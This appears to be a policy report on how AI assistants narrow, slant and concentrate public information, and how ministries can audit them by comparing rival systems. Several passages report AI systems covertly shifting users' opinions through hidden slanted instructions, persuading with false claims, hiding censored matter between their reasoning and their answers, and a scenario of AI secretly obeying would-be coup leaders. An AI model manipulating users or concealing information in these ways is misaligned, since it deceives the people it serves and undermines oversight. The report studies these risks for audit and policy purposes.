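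The further training made the answers more alike and pushed them towards technology. The odds that a large finished model would mention renewable energy were about 45 times those for a smaller raw one. Peter and colleagues describe this as almost 50 times more likely, which overstates the change because it treats odds as probabilities. With the same change in odds, a topic found in 10% of the raw model's answers would appear in about 83% of the finished model's, which is still a very large shift. The answers mentioned alternative economic systems and social or political approaches much less often.

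Nuclear energy also became rarer in the output of the open-weight models, whereas it and carbon pricing appeared more often in that of the commercial ones. On poverty and homelessness, the finished models' output included more about universal basic income and retraining, and less about reforming pensions or the rules for landlords. These changes are hard to attribute to a single political programme. Other tests are needed to detect deliberate slant, but whatever the cause, a ministry that asked for policy options would get a short list with certain kinds of option missing.

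The questions may have exaggerated the effect. Peter and colleagues asked for a single sentence on the best or most promising solution, and a person would probably also answer with something well known. When they told commercial models to brainstorm before answering, a few of the missing topics came back. ClimateGPT, a model specialised in climate questions, kept more of the original range. The researchers take this as support for having many specialised models, but one example is weak evidence for that.

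### Sushi, Christmas and Diwali

Culture is harder to split into claims, so researchers mostly measure how similar people's writing becomes. For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) recruited 60 people in India and 58 in the United States. Participants wrote in English about their favourite food, public figure and festival, then wrote an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. A random group in each country saw GPT-4o suggestions as they typed and could accept one by pressing a key.

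The first food the system suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. No Indian writing without AI chose sushi, but three of the 36 writing with AI did. Christmas's share of the Indian essays barely rose, from 12.5% to 13.9%. The bigger change was in how people described their own customs. Indians writing about Diwali without AI mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi and lighting earthen lamps. Essays written with AI tended towards family gatherings, gifts and happiness, and could almost have been about any festival.

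Agarwal and colleagues used software that compares meaning to score how similar Indian and American essays on the same subject were. The average score rose from 0.48 without AI suggestions to 0.54 with them. They also trained a simple program to predict which country a writer came from. It was right 90.6% of the time for essays written without AI and 83.5% for those written with it. For the emails alone, which contained no telltale dishes or festivals, its accuracy fell from 82.9% to 60%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

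AI changed how both groups wrote, but Indians using it came closer to the way Americans write unaided than Americans using it came to the way Indians write unaided. Grammar correction doesn't explain the difference, because the suggestions reduced mistakes by a similar amount in both groups. The Indians' vocabulary became more varied with AI, reaching the American level, so individual essays can become richer even as essays overall become more similar.

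These differences are modest, and they look more certain than they are because the similarity scores repeatedly compare the same few dozen writers with one another. The participants wrote short texts in one sitting and, unlike users of a chat assistant, couldn't tell the system anything about themselves. The experiment also didn't test whether anyone kept writing this way afterwards. A review of other research, described in USC Dornsife's *AI is changing more than your writing*, is consistent with these results. It found that models often reflect the outlook of Western, high-income, educated, liberal men.

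Some people think the uniformity could have benefits. Liapis and Panagopoulos cite an experiment by Doshi and Hauser (2024) in which writers who got ideas from AI produced stories that readers rated as more creative, though the stories were also more alike. In *The Variance Paradox*, Ghafouri (2025) argues that sameness within each field can lead to new ideas across fields. If AI puts cancer research and Alzheimer's research into the same plain terms, a scientist in one field may notice a compound from the other that she would have missed in its original jargon. Variety would first fall, then recover as people combined ideas from distant fields.

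This is plausible, and standard parts and shared formats have often helped inventors. But Ghafouri offers a framework and predictions without new data. He expects variety to recover only if people select from AI output and rework it. If they accept it unchanged, he predicts that variety will fall and stay low. In the Indian experiment, AI wrote about half the text of the average essay by Indian participants who used it.

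### Beliefs that return as evidence

Suppose many people tell their AI assistant that heat pumps can't warm old houses, and the provider trains the next version partly on those conversations. When they ask again, the assistant agrees with them. They take this as independent confirmation and become more certain, and their greater certainty goes into the training data for the version after that. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes that this loop could lock a whole population into false beliefs, because people and models count the same evidence repeatedly.

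The proof of lock-in covers a simple case in which *n* users share one AI and never speak to each other. Everyone keeps receiving honest but imprecise evidence about some quantity. Let *a* be the weight that training gives to each user's belief, and *b* the weight that each user gives to the AI's belief, with *b* = 1 if they trust it as much as their own. Everyone's beliefs settle on the truth if *n* × *a* × *b* is less than 1, but on a wrong answer if it is greater than 1, however much good evidence arrives. With 100 users, lock-in occurs when both weights are just above 0.1.

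The weights are unlikely to stay the same as the group grows, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge, so the condition may not be met even with a billion users. If training treated all the users together as a single witness, *a* would be 1/*n* and the condition would reduce to *b* > 1. Lock-in would then require people to trust the AI more than their own evidence. Some people probably do on subjects where they have little evidence of their own, such as tax law.

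Qiu and colleagues also ran a simulation in which a language model played 100 people who repeatedly consulted an AI authority on four contested questions. The authority knew only what the 100 believed. In every case their views converged near one extreme. But the simulated people were told to trust the authority and could not check its answers against the world, so the simulation mostly illustrates the theory.

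The evidence from real users comes from WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models through a free site over about a year. Qiu and colleagues measured the variety of ideas in users' own messages, concentrating on morals, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among users of GPT-4 but rose among users of the older GPT-3.5. The site switched to a newer version of a model three times, and each time the trend in variety bent downwards, as it would if models trained on more recent human data were narrowing people's ideas.

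When Qiu and colleagues followed the most active 1% of users individually, all six measures fell after version changes, but only two of the drops were statistically significant. They aren't certain why the drops occurred, and they call the evidence preliminary. People's messages also reflect what they wanted from the model that day more than what they believe. For example, a user who finds the new version good at spreadsheets may stop asking it about religion.

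This doesn't contradict Wright and colleagues' finding that newer models are more varied, since they counted claims in the models' answers while Qiu and colleagues counted ideas in the users' messages. The answers could become more varied even as the messages become less so. Each model's answers could also become more varied while different companies' models grow more alike, and Kim and colleagues' work on shared errors suggests that the models may be growing more alike. None of these studies measures the range of claims that people take in from all the assistants they use.

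### One public or many

Most of this research tested models that knew nothing about the user. Assistants increasingly remember their users, and one that adapts to each person could divide the public instead of making it uniform. *The Basic B*** Effect* (2025) compared AI agents that made choices for people. Generic agents pulled everyone towards popular options, while personalised agents preserved the differences between people but narrowed each person's choices to what they already liked. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a mathematical model of writers, who can converge on one style if they share an assistant but can each settle into a separate style if their assistants are personalised.

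Qiu and colleagues argue that personalisation only replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones. That may be too pessimistic, because tailored advice worked best for the scientists in Fazelpour and colleagues' study. But the AI in that study tailored its advice to what would succeed, whereas a company might tailor answers to what keeps a customer happy.

Researchers can separate the two dangers by calculating the Hill–Shannon index twice, once for the claims a typical person hears and once for all the claims heard across the population. Dividing the second figure by the first gives the effective number of separate publics. Ecologists use the same split to compare variety within and between habitats, and *More Is Not More* (2026) applies a version of it to opinions simulated by language models.

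| What people hear | Index for a typical person | Index for everyone together | Separate publics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone hears all twelve | 12 | 12 | 1 |
| Everyone hears the same three | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Four equal groups each hear a different three | 3 | 12 | 4 |

A regulator who calculated only the index for everyone together would rate the third society as healthy as the first, even though neighbours in the third could argue about the tax without having any claims in common. Counting only separate publics would miss the difference between the first society and the second.

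No published study seems to have collected these figures for a real population, though it wouldn't be difficult. A ministry could recruit a few hundred volunteers of different ages, regions and politics and have them put the same fifty questions to their usual assistants, from their own accounts, with memory switched on. Each volunteer would ask every question twice, in separate conversations. The difference between one person's two answers shows how much answers vary by chance. Any further difference between people who use the same assistant is probably due to personalisation. Repeating the same questions every year would show how the figures were changing.

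The ministry would also want to know how much of this reaches people's own thinking. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) offers a way to measure it. Participants discussed a personal dilemma with an AI, then wrote advice about it. The researchers compared each text with the participant's own conversation and with someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. The advice shared more words with the participant's own conversation, though people rarely copied more than a word or two in a row. The model would be making people more alike if their writing came to resemble strangers' conversations as closely as their own, and less alike if it resembled only their own. The comparison should include some people who use no assistant, because a big news story can also make everyone sound alike.

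## Comparing rival systems to find slant

An assistant's answers can be slanted even if they are accurate and varied. Experiments suggest that slant can change what people think or do, often without their noticing.

### What slant does to users

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, asked 299 Americans, about half Democrats and half Republicans, to act as a city's mayor and divide money among education, welfare, public safety and veterans' services. Each participant then discussed the budget with a chatbot and could revise it afterward. Every chatbot ran on GPT-3.5, but hidden instructions gave some a liberal slant and others a conservative one. Democrats who got the conservative version cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who got the liberal version raised education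 by 5.0 points and cut public safety by 6.6. All four changes differed significantly from those of people who got a neutral version.

In another task, the same people asked the chatbot about little-known political topics, such as covenant marriage. About 81% began by asking what the topic was, much as they would with a search engine. Even so, the slanted versions moved opinions in five of the eight comparisons with the neutral version.

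Only 54% of the people who got a slanted chatbot recognised the slant, and those who did seemed to be influenced as much as those who didn't, though the study may have been too small to detect a difference. The slanted versions used much the same persuasive techniques as the neutral one but stressed different things, which a chatbot can do without saying anything false. The conservative version talked about safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal one about a fairer society.

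Writing aids can have a similar effect. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. An aid that favoured one side changed both what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (*Science Advances*, March 2026) reports two further experiments by several of the same researchers.

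In one experiment, described in Dolan's *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (2026), 1,485 people wrote about standardised tests in education. As they typed, some saw AI suggestions that favoured the tests. On a five-point scale, their opinions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those of people who wrote alone. The shift also occurred among the roughly 30% who accepted none of the suggestions. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had less effect. *Reactive Writers* (2026) offers a possible reason: people writing with AI stop searching their own memories for ideas and start judging the ones on the screen.

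About three-quarters of the people who got suggestions called them reasonable and balanced, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. In the second experiment, with 1,097 people, the researchers told some participants about the bias before they wrote and others immediately afterwards, but neither warning reduced the shift.

Warnings can help in other settings. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, people sorted patterns of dark and light cells, and some people had help from a simulated AI that gave wrong advice about one kind of pattern. Later in the experiment, people who had been warned that the AI could make mistakes got 15% of those patterns wrong, compared with 24% for people who had its help without a warning and 6% for people who never had its help. Warnings may work better when people can check the answer, as they could here by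 looking at the cells.

People are also poor judges of what has influenced them. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that participants thought an accurate algorithm had influenced them more than a biased one, when the two had influenced them equally. A ministry will therefore learn little by surveying its staff about whether their assistant is slanted.

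### When the system sets out to persuade

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested systems that were openly trying to change minds. Their four experiments covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In one, the AI competed with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and were paid to prepare. Compared with a non-political chat, the debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and the AI moved them 4.6 points further. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7 pence and the AI by about 21.

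The researchers didn't tell people whether they were talking to an AI or ask them to guess. Knowing might have made little difference, since *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* found that telling readers didn't make the messages less persuasive.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the debaters' typing speed and message length, it did no better than debaters they had coached. Inaccurate claims persuaded people about as well as accurate ones, and people's sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of its claims were false (a correlation of 0.05).

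When the researchers contacted people again, a median of ten months later, the effect of one conversation with the AI on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. But people use assistants every day, and Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether the effects of repeated conversations add up. They also point out that if both sides in a campaign use the best AI, its suppliers gain power by deciding which positions it will argue for.

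A shift of two points could decide a close election if everyone used one assistant with one slant. If people used several assistants with different slants, the shifts would partly cancel out.

### How to run an audit

Users are unreliable judges of slant, so an institution has to test for it. Its auditors can begin by writing some questions on which informed people disagree and others with settled answers. The settled questions show whether a system is simply weak. Many of the contested questions should come in pairs that ask the same thing about two parties, two countries, or the provider and its competitor. The auditors should fix the questions and scoring rules before they see any answers, so that they can't choose them to get the results they expected.

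The questions should sound like something a user would ask. Models give inconsistent answers to political questionnaires, so for *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* (2026), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues instead asked models to describe political figures, with requests such as "Tell me about Edward Snowden." They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked how positive the description was.

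The auditors then put each question to both the consumer product and the developer interface, which other companies' software uses to reach the model. The consumer product may add instructions, filters, web search and a memory of the user, so a difference between the two sets of answers helps to locate the cause of a slant. The auditors should also ask in several languages. Buyl and colleagues found that the same model's portrayals changed with the language, but answers in English, French and Spanish leaned in similar directions. Adding Arabic, Chinese or Russian would therefore probably reveal more than adding a third Western European language. *It's the humans, not the data* (Bladon, 2026) traces geopolitical bias to the later stages of training and reports that the language of the prompt amplifies it.

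Answers vary by chance, so auditors need to ask each question in perhaps ten separate conversations. They record each answer's content and any refusals, evasions or omissions. To spot omissions, they need a list of facts that a full answer would contain. They can collect most of these by pooling the systems' answers, but must add others from other sources in case every system leaves out the same fact.

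Next, they remove the systems' names, shuffle the answers and give them to at least two raters with different politics, who score them separately. Buyl and colleagues had each model rate its own descriptions, which was practical for the thousands they collected, but a slanted model may rate its own slanted descriptions as neutral. An audit should have people rate at least a sample.

Finally, the auditors check disagreements against primary documents, such as laws, court judgments and official statistics, because two assistants that contradict a third may both be wrong.

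### A worked example

Suppose a ministry audits assistants A, B and C because it buys software from A's provider. It asks each assistant ten questions with settled answers, ten about fines on other technology companies, and ten about fines on A's provider. It asks each question ten times, in one language, which gives 100 answers from each assistant for each set of ten questions. These figures are invented.

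| Answers out of 100 that state the key fact | A's app | A's developer interface | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled facts | 97 | 97 | 96 | 95 |
| Fines on other companies | 84 | 86 | 82 | 85 |
| Fines on A's provider | 41 | 83 | 80 | 84 |

A's app mentions its own provider's fines about half as often as B and C do. A matches them on everything else, so general weakness doesn't explain the gap. The ministry could have noticed the drop from 84 to 41 by testing A alone, but A's provider could have replied that its fines were less well known. The results from B and C rule that out, because both mention those fines about as often as anyone else's. A's underlying model also has the information, since the figure through the developer interface is 83. The omission probably comes from something in the app, such as an instruction, a filter or its choice of web pages.

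The auditors then check whether the difference could be due to chance. The hundred answers come from only ten questions, so they compare the systems question by question. A's app scores below B on nine of the ten, which would happen only about 1% of the time if the two systems were alike. The auditors also read the official decisions and find that a court has annulled one of the nine fines, so A's app was right to leave it out. Without that question, A's app scores lower on eight of nine, which would happen by chance about 2% of the time.

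The audit shows that A's app underreports fines on its provider, but not that anyone intended this. The ministry could ask the provider for the app's instructions, tell staff to use B or C for questions about that company, and repeat the test after the next update. Two raters would each need 40 hours to rate all 1,200 answers at two minutes per answer.

Buyl and colleagues doubt that any political position is neutral, and warn that governments could abuse rules that require neutrality. This audit doesn't need a neutral position, because fines are public record and reporting other companies' fines but not the provider's is a double standard on almost any view. If the assistants differed only over whether such fines are good policy, the ministry could publish the difference and let readers judge.

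### DeepSeek's missing answers

When a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek refused to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, anyone who knew about it could notice the refusal without checking a rival system. An omission is harder to notice in a fluent answer.

*R1dacted* (2025) tested DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that had contributed to R1's training, on 10,030 prompts that had triggered censorship in R1. V3 refused 0.5% of them and gave another 12.9% stock replies that were positive about China and didn't properly answer the question. Choosing prompts that R1 had already failed exaggerates the gap between the models, but the comparison still suggests that R1's evasions were not simply due to missing information.

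*Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compared R1's answers with the reasoning it displays before them, so it didn't need a second model. The study examined 99 topics that appear most often in an archive of articles censored in China, including criticism of Xi Jinping and the labour rights movement. In nearly all of them, the reasoning contained more keywords related to the question than the answer did. Some gap is normal because a model's reasoning often restates the question, but R1 repeatedly named sensitive matters in its reasoning and then left them out of its answer.

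Both studies depended on people outside the system who knew what to look for. A user who didn't know, and whose assistant hid its reasoning, would have been much more likely to notice an omission if they had also asked a rival system.

### Grok's changed instructions

In May 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when replying to unrelated posts on X. xAI said someone had changed the instructions for these replies without authorisation, and it began publishing the instructions.

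Users noticed the change without checking a rival system because the replies were so plainly off topic. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, the replies would have looked ordinary, and comparing them with another assistant's would have been one of the few ways to notice it. The comparison still couldn't have shown who had changed what, which only xAI could say.

### Do models share their makers' politics?

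Buyl and colleagues could not have done their study without rival models, because they measured only how models differ from one another. At the end of 2024 they asked 19 models about 3,991 political figures in the six official UN languages, using each model only in languages it supported. Chinese models answering in Chinese and American models answering in English differed most over figures such as Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists, whom the American models portrayed more favourably.

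Models from the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable than xAI's Grok to figures associated with equality and sustainability, and less favourable to those associated with national sovereignty. In China, Alibaba's model was more favourable to the United States and Europe than Baidu's was, perhaps because Alibaba wants to sell abroad.

The study's title claims more than its evidence shows. The researchers didn't measure the creators' beliefs, and they couldn't separate the effects of training text, later training and local law. Buyl and colleagues' 2024 preprint also reported that the models from Anthropic and OpenAI resembled xAI's, which is hard to explain by the politics of those companies' leaders. The safer conclusion is that choosing a model also means choosing a slant, and that a user who sees only one model can't tell how it differs from the others. The preprint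 recommends that regulators try to prevent monopolies and make developers disclose the choices that affect a model's slant.

### Tools that show two answers at once

The French state runs a website that makes such comparisons easy. *compar:IA* (2026) describes it as a public service, developed inside the government to collect people's preferences between AI answers. Most such data is in English, so the site collects it mostly in French. A user types a question, sees answers from two anonymous models, and can vote for the better one. The site names the models only after the vote, so a company's reputation can't influence the vote.

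By 7 February 2026, people had entered over 600,000 prompts and cast 250,000 votes. That is a lot for a government website, but tiny compared with ChatGPT's billions of sessions a month. Few users seem to visit to compare two particular assistants. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) analysed 137,293 votes that picked a winner in French conversations. The site had paired the models at random for 72% of these votes, and users had chosen the pair for only 19%.

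The votes also measure which answer people liked, and people may well like a slanted answer that agrees with them. *What Wins a Vote?* examines whether formatting, length and varied vocabulary affect the result. The conversations could be more useful to auditors than the votes, because they show how people really phrase their questions, and the French government publishes them under open licences.

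Commercial products such as Quora's Poe also let subscribers query models from several companies. Access alone may not achieve much, since the Beijing students mostly ignored their free tool. A product that merges several models' answers into one could reach people who would never compare them. But if it hides the disagreements, its users again see only one answer, and the company decides what to leave out. An institution buying such a product should ask for one that shows the disagreements.

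### How an audit can miss slant

Comparing assistants won't reveal a slant or an error that all of them share. Fisher and colleagues' supposedly neutral chatbot made both Democrats and Republicans more favourable to topics that liberals usually support. If every assistant on sale did the same, an audit would find no difference between them. Auditors therefore need documents and raters from outside, and it helps to include a model from a country with different politics, even if that model has an obvious slant.

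An assistant may also give different users different answers. *LLMs are ideological chameleons*, a study of Brazilian politics, discusses models that adapt to the user and create personalised echo chambers. An auditor with a new account sees only the answers given to a user with no history. She could create accounts with invented histories, such as a young socialist's and a retired police officer's, but a provider might recognise test accounts and treat them differently. Volunteers who ask the questions from their own accounts, as in the proposed test for separate publics, are harder to detect, but they must share some private data with the auditors.

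Actions are harder to audit than answers. If an assistant books a heat-pump installer, there may be no text to rate, and the homeowner makes the request only once. Auditors can give several assistants the same job for the same imaginary house and record which firms they choose. If one assistant picked a firm that pays its provider a commission in 60 of 100 trials, and its rivals picked that firm in about 20, the difference would be a good reason to investigate. To find out what happened to real customers, the auditors would need the provider's records of which firms the assistant considered and why it rejected them.

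Outsiders rarely get such records. Buyl and colleagues couldn't identify the causes of the differences they found because developers disclose too little about how they build their models. But there can be good reasons for secrecy. Hackenburg and colleagues released only 24 example conversations because the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the work, doesn't allow transcripts to be shared with third parties. Many transcripts contain personal data, and someone could use transcripts labelled with how they affected people's opinions to train a more persuasive system. A regulator could deal with both problems by letting approved auditors read such records on a secure computer without taking copies.

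A provider can also change its product the day after an audit. A yearly test would probably have missed Grok's changed instructions, but a daily test using the same fifty questions might have caught them if one of the questions had triggered the unusual replies. A ministry has more leverage than an outside researcher because it can set conditions before it signs a contract. It could require the provider to permit daily tests, give notice of changes to the model or its instructions, keep records of the assistant's actions, and let the ministry publish its findings.

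## Deciding how many AI developers to allow

A ministry can compare AI assistants only if several companies make them. However, some researchers think that more developers make a disaster more likely, because rivals cut corners to stay ahead and each extra company is one more place where something can go wrong. A government may therefore have to accept either less safety or fewer systems to compare.

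### Why rivals may cut corners

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of ability between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its ability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster.

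Every team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At an enmity of 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams, *µ* and *e* are both 1, and no team knows anyone's ability, even its own. If both choose a safety level of 0.50, each has an even chance of winning. A team that drops to 0.49 raises its chance by about one percentage point. Winning is worth about 0.5 to it, since its AI would work half the time, so it gains 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and in those cases its AI is now one percentage point more likely to fail, so it loses 0.005. Neither team has a reason to change, and the risk of disaster stays at 50%.

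With five teams at a safety level of 0.50, each team gains the same amount from cutting safety but loses only 0.002, because it would have won only a fifth of the time. All five keep cutting until safety reaches 0.20, where the gain has also fallen to 0.002 and the risk of disaster is 80%. In general, the risk for *n* teams is 1 − *µ*/(*e* × *n*), or zero if *µ* is at least *e* × *n*.

The paper gives similar formulas for teams that know their own ability and for teams that know everyone's. The table applies all three formulas to a harsh race, where *µ* and *e* are 1, and to a mild one, where *µ* is 5 and *e* is 0.5. Ability matters much more in the mild race, because a team gains only one point by dropping every precaution.

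| Whose ability each team knows | Harsh race, two teams | Harsh race, five teams | Mild race, two teams | Mild race, five teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own | 67% | 83% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

Extra teams usually raise the risk, but they lower it in the mild race when each team knows only its own ability. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one. When everyone's ability is public, the leader cuts safety if the second team is close behind, which is more likely with five teams than with two. AI companies are probably closest to this public case, since public benchmarks show roughly how good each company's released models are.

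Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. The first formula multiplies the two, so five teams with an enmity of 0.4 run the same risk as two with an enmity of 1. A government that can't or won't reduce the number of developers could still try to make losing less painful, for instance by encouraging developers to share discoveries.

The model has one race and one winner, whereas a real company whose AI comes second can still sell it. The model also leaves out the customers, courts and regulators who might punish carelessness, and it makes a sole developer look safer than it would be. In the model, a lone team takes every precaution because it has nobody to beat, and this rules out a disaster. A real team might not know which precautions it needed. The model is a good reason to expect competition to put pressure on safety, but its percentages are not forecasts.

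### More holders of a dangerous capability

Extra developers can add risk even if they don't race each other. Suppose each company with a model capable of serious cyberattacks has a 2% chance per year of losing control of it through theft, an accident or a rogue employee. If there are five such companies and they fail independently, the chance that at least one loses control in a given year is 9.6% (1 − 0.98⁵). With ten, it is 18.3%.

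If the same attack would work on all five, the figure is closer to 2%, though the attacker would then get all five models. So shared weaknesses, which make rivals less useful for comparison, can also reduce the danger of adding more of them.

On these numbers, one project would be safer than five only if its own yearly risk were below 9.6%, which is not certain. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Forethought, a research organisation that studies advanced AI, expects a single project to have fewer systems to defend and more money and government help to defend them. But it would be a more tempting target and might face serious attacks sooner. If it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than several smaller projects combined. Forethought concludes that a single project would probably do more to protect models from less capable thieves than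 from China, which would have the means and a stronger motive to steal them.

A limit on developers would also have to cover open-weight models. The best of these have trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

### One project and the people who control it

Artificial general intelligence is roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Some proposals would merge all Western work on it into one project. Forethought agrees that this would reduce racing between Western companies, but perhaps not by much. Teams inside the project could still race one another, and regulation could also slow companies that stay separate. Rivals can also make one another safer by examining each other's systems, publishing safety research to look responsible, and selling safer products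 to customers who can tell which products are safer.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its computing power, it might build a longer lead and so have more time to slow down when the technology became most dangerous. But China might pool its own in response, and a larger American project could lose time to bureaucracy. A government that had merged its companies to beat China might also find it politically difficult to pause near the end of the race.

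It is clearer that a single project would concentrate power. It would have no Western rival with both the expertise to spot misconduct and a reason to expose it. It would have less reason to sell its best systems cheaply, or at all, and it would probably work very closely with the government. Its mistakes would affect everyone, and anyone who wanted to hide something would have only one organisation to control or pay off.

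The project's designers could add safeguards, such as letting many companies sell its services or forbidding it to lobby politicians or invest in the media. Forethought worries that these would be only policies, which a very powerful project could drop, whereas a company with competitors has to keep selling to survive. Forethought tentatively concludes that merging AI projects into one would do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power. It also thinks that how well either arrangement is run matters more than the number of projects, and says its conclusion about merging could be wrong if only a single project could be made secure or if regulation failed to restrain a race.

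Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) considers the worst outcome, in which a few people use AI to seize a state. Today they would need soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate, and those people can refuse. Much more advanced AI could remove that check if it did their work and obeyed one person, openly or in secret. A few people might also keep the strongest systems for themselves. Forethought thinks the danger is significantly greater with a single project but still serious with several, because the head of any one company might try to misuse its systems. It therefore recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers, and that developers share powerful capabilities with several independent groups.

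Both works come from one organisation and rest on argument rather than measurement, so they shouldn't count as two separate findings. Their strongest point is that a project without rivals loses the outsiders best able to catch it out just when it most needs them, and this doesn't depend on forecasting a coup.

### Limiting dangerous training or limiting information

The racing model is about training extremely dangerous systems, while most of the case for comparison is about supplying information. A government could restrict that kind of training without restricting the supply of information.

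For example, a government could require a licence to train a model above some level of capability and let anyone build less capable assistants. A homeowner who wants a second opinion about her heat pump doesn't need a model that can break into a bank's computers. Her second assistant doesn't have to be the most accurate one, either. In the earlier drug example, a rival that made three times as many mistakes as the leader still flagged 70% of the leader's errors.

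Some politicians would allow no one to develop the most dangerous systems. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that in November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic congresswoman from Arizona, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people in almost every field. Such a ban could still leave people with dozens of ordinary AI assistants.

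Companies build their assistants from the same models that raise security worries. If only one company could train the most capable models, its assistant would probably become the best, and most customters might switch to it. Within a few years, the limit on training would then also limit people's sources of information, though no one had decided that it should.

Forethought outlines two compromises. In the first, a central project does only the basic training and safety tests, then shares models close to its best with many private companies, which adapt and sell them. In the second, several companies train their own models but need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable one. The first would limit the central project's power over prices and products, but the companies' assistants would inherit errors from the same original model. The second would preserve separately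 trained models, so it is better for a ministry that wants answers to compare, although the approving body would become a single point of control.

A different approach would limit how companies use their computing power. *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), an opinion column in Townhall, proposes that each leading developer use at least 75% of its computing power to serve users. It cites an estimate that they currently use less than 40% for this. Such a rule could slow all the developers, but it wouldn't make them more equal, because a company with eight times as much computing power as its rival would still have eight times as much left for training.

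### When a small lead grows

A single developer could emerge without anyone choosing it, because a company that gets ahead may be able to use its AI to get further ahead. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from more than 50 benchmarks, showed little sign of this up to June 2026. GPT-4 led the index for 352 days from March 2023. Between February 2024 and June 2026, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leading model held it for about seven weeks, according to Epoch AI.

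These figures count models rather than companies, so they overstate the competition. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days and OpenAI's o1 then led for another 98, so one company held the lead for more than six months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* treats the shorter leads as a sign of much fiercer competition, which is only partly right.

Any increase in the score, however small, also counts as a new lead. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro led at the end of the period with 161.29, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 161.00, a gap far smaller than the uncertainty in either score. This small gap is better evidence of close competition than the number of changes in the lead. But every model to lead the index since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI found in a separate comparison that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average. A government outside the United States might therefore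 see several competing companies, all from one country.

ChatGPT had the most users of any standalone assistant throughout 2025 and the first half of 2026, even though there was a new leader every seven weeks.

Past changes may also be a poor guide once AI does most AI research. Suppose company A is two months ahead of company B, and the first fully automated research team works ten times as fast as people. In the two months before B automates its own research, A makes as much progress as people would in 20 months. B then speeds up too and remains two months behind, but those two months now represent a much larger difference in what the systems can do. B could still close the gap by copying A's discoveries or finding a better method.

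The cost of training also favours having fewer developers. Suppose it costs £10 billion to train a competitive model and all sales together bring in £25 billion. Two equal companies would take £12.5 billion each and cover their costs, but three would take about £8.3 billion each and lose money. If the cost rose to £13 billion, only one company could cover it. Forethought uses this kind of reasoning to argue that high costs favour fewer developers but not necessarily just one, since revenue may grow too.

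To stop a lead from becoming overwhelming, the paper suggests requiring the leader either to offer other companies cheap access to models close to its best or to sell them models trained with about a tenth of the computing power. Both measures would restrain the leader's market power, but they would do much less to help people compare answers, because a company that sells answers from the leader's older model can't give a second opinion that is independent of the leader.

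A regulator could watch for a growing lead by recording, every few months, the gap between different companies' best models and how long each company, rather than each model, has stayed ahead. It would also need figures for unreleased models, because companies use new models internally before selling them. One company could already have a large lead while the public models still scored about the same.

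### Governments and security restrictions

A government could also choose the winner itself. A commission of the US Congress has called for a Manhattan Project for AI, and Forethought warns that a government project could gain a lead of many years. A government could instead contract with several companies. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores another option, a project run jointly by several governments. Shared control would make it harder for one president to misuse the system, but everyone would still depend on one system.

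Security restrictions can concentrate power even when nobody plans it. In April 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview model could find software vulnerabilities by itself, and that partners in a programme called Project Glasswing had used it to find and fix bugs before its public release. This early access seems to have been useful. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious vulnerabilities in June, more than 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that AI found many of them.

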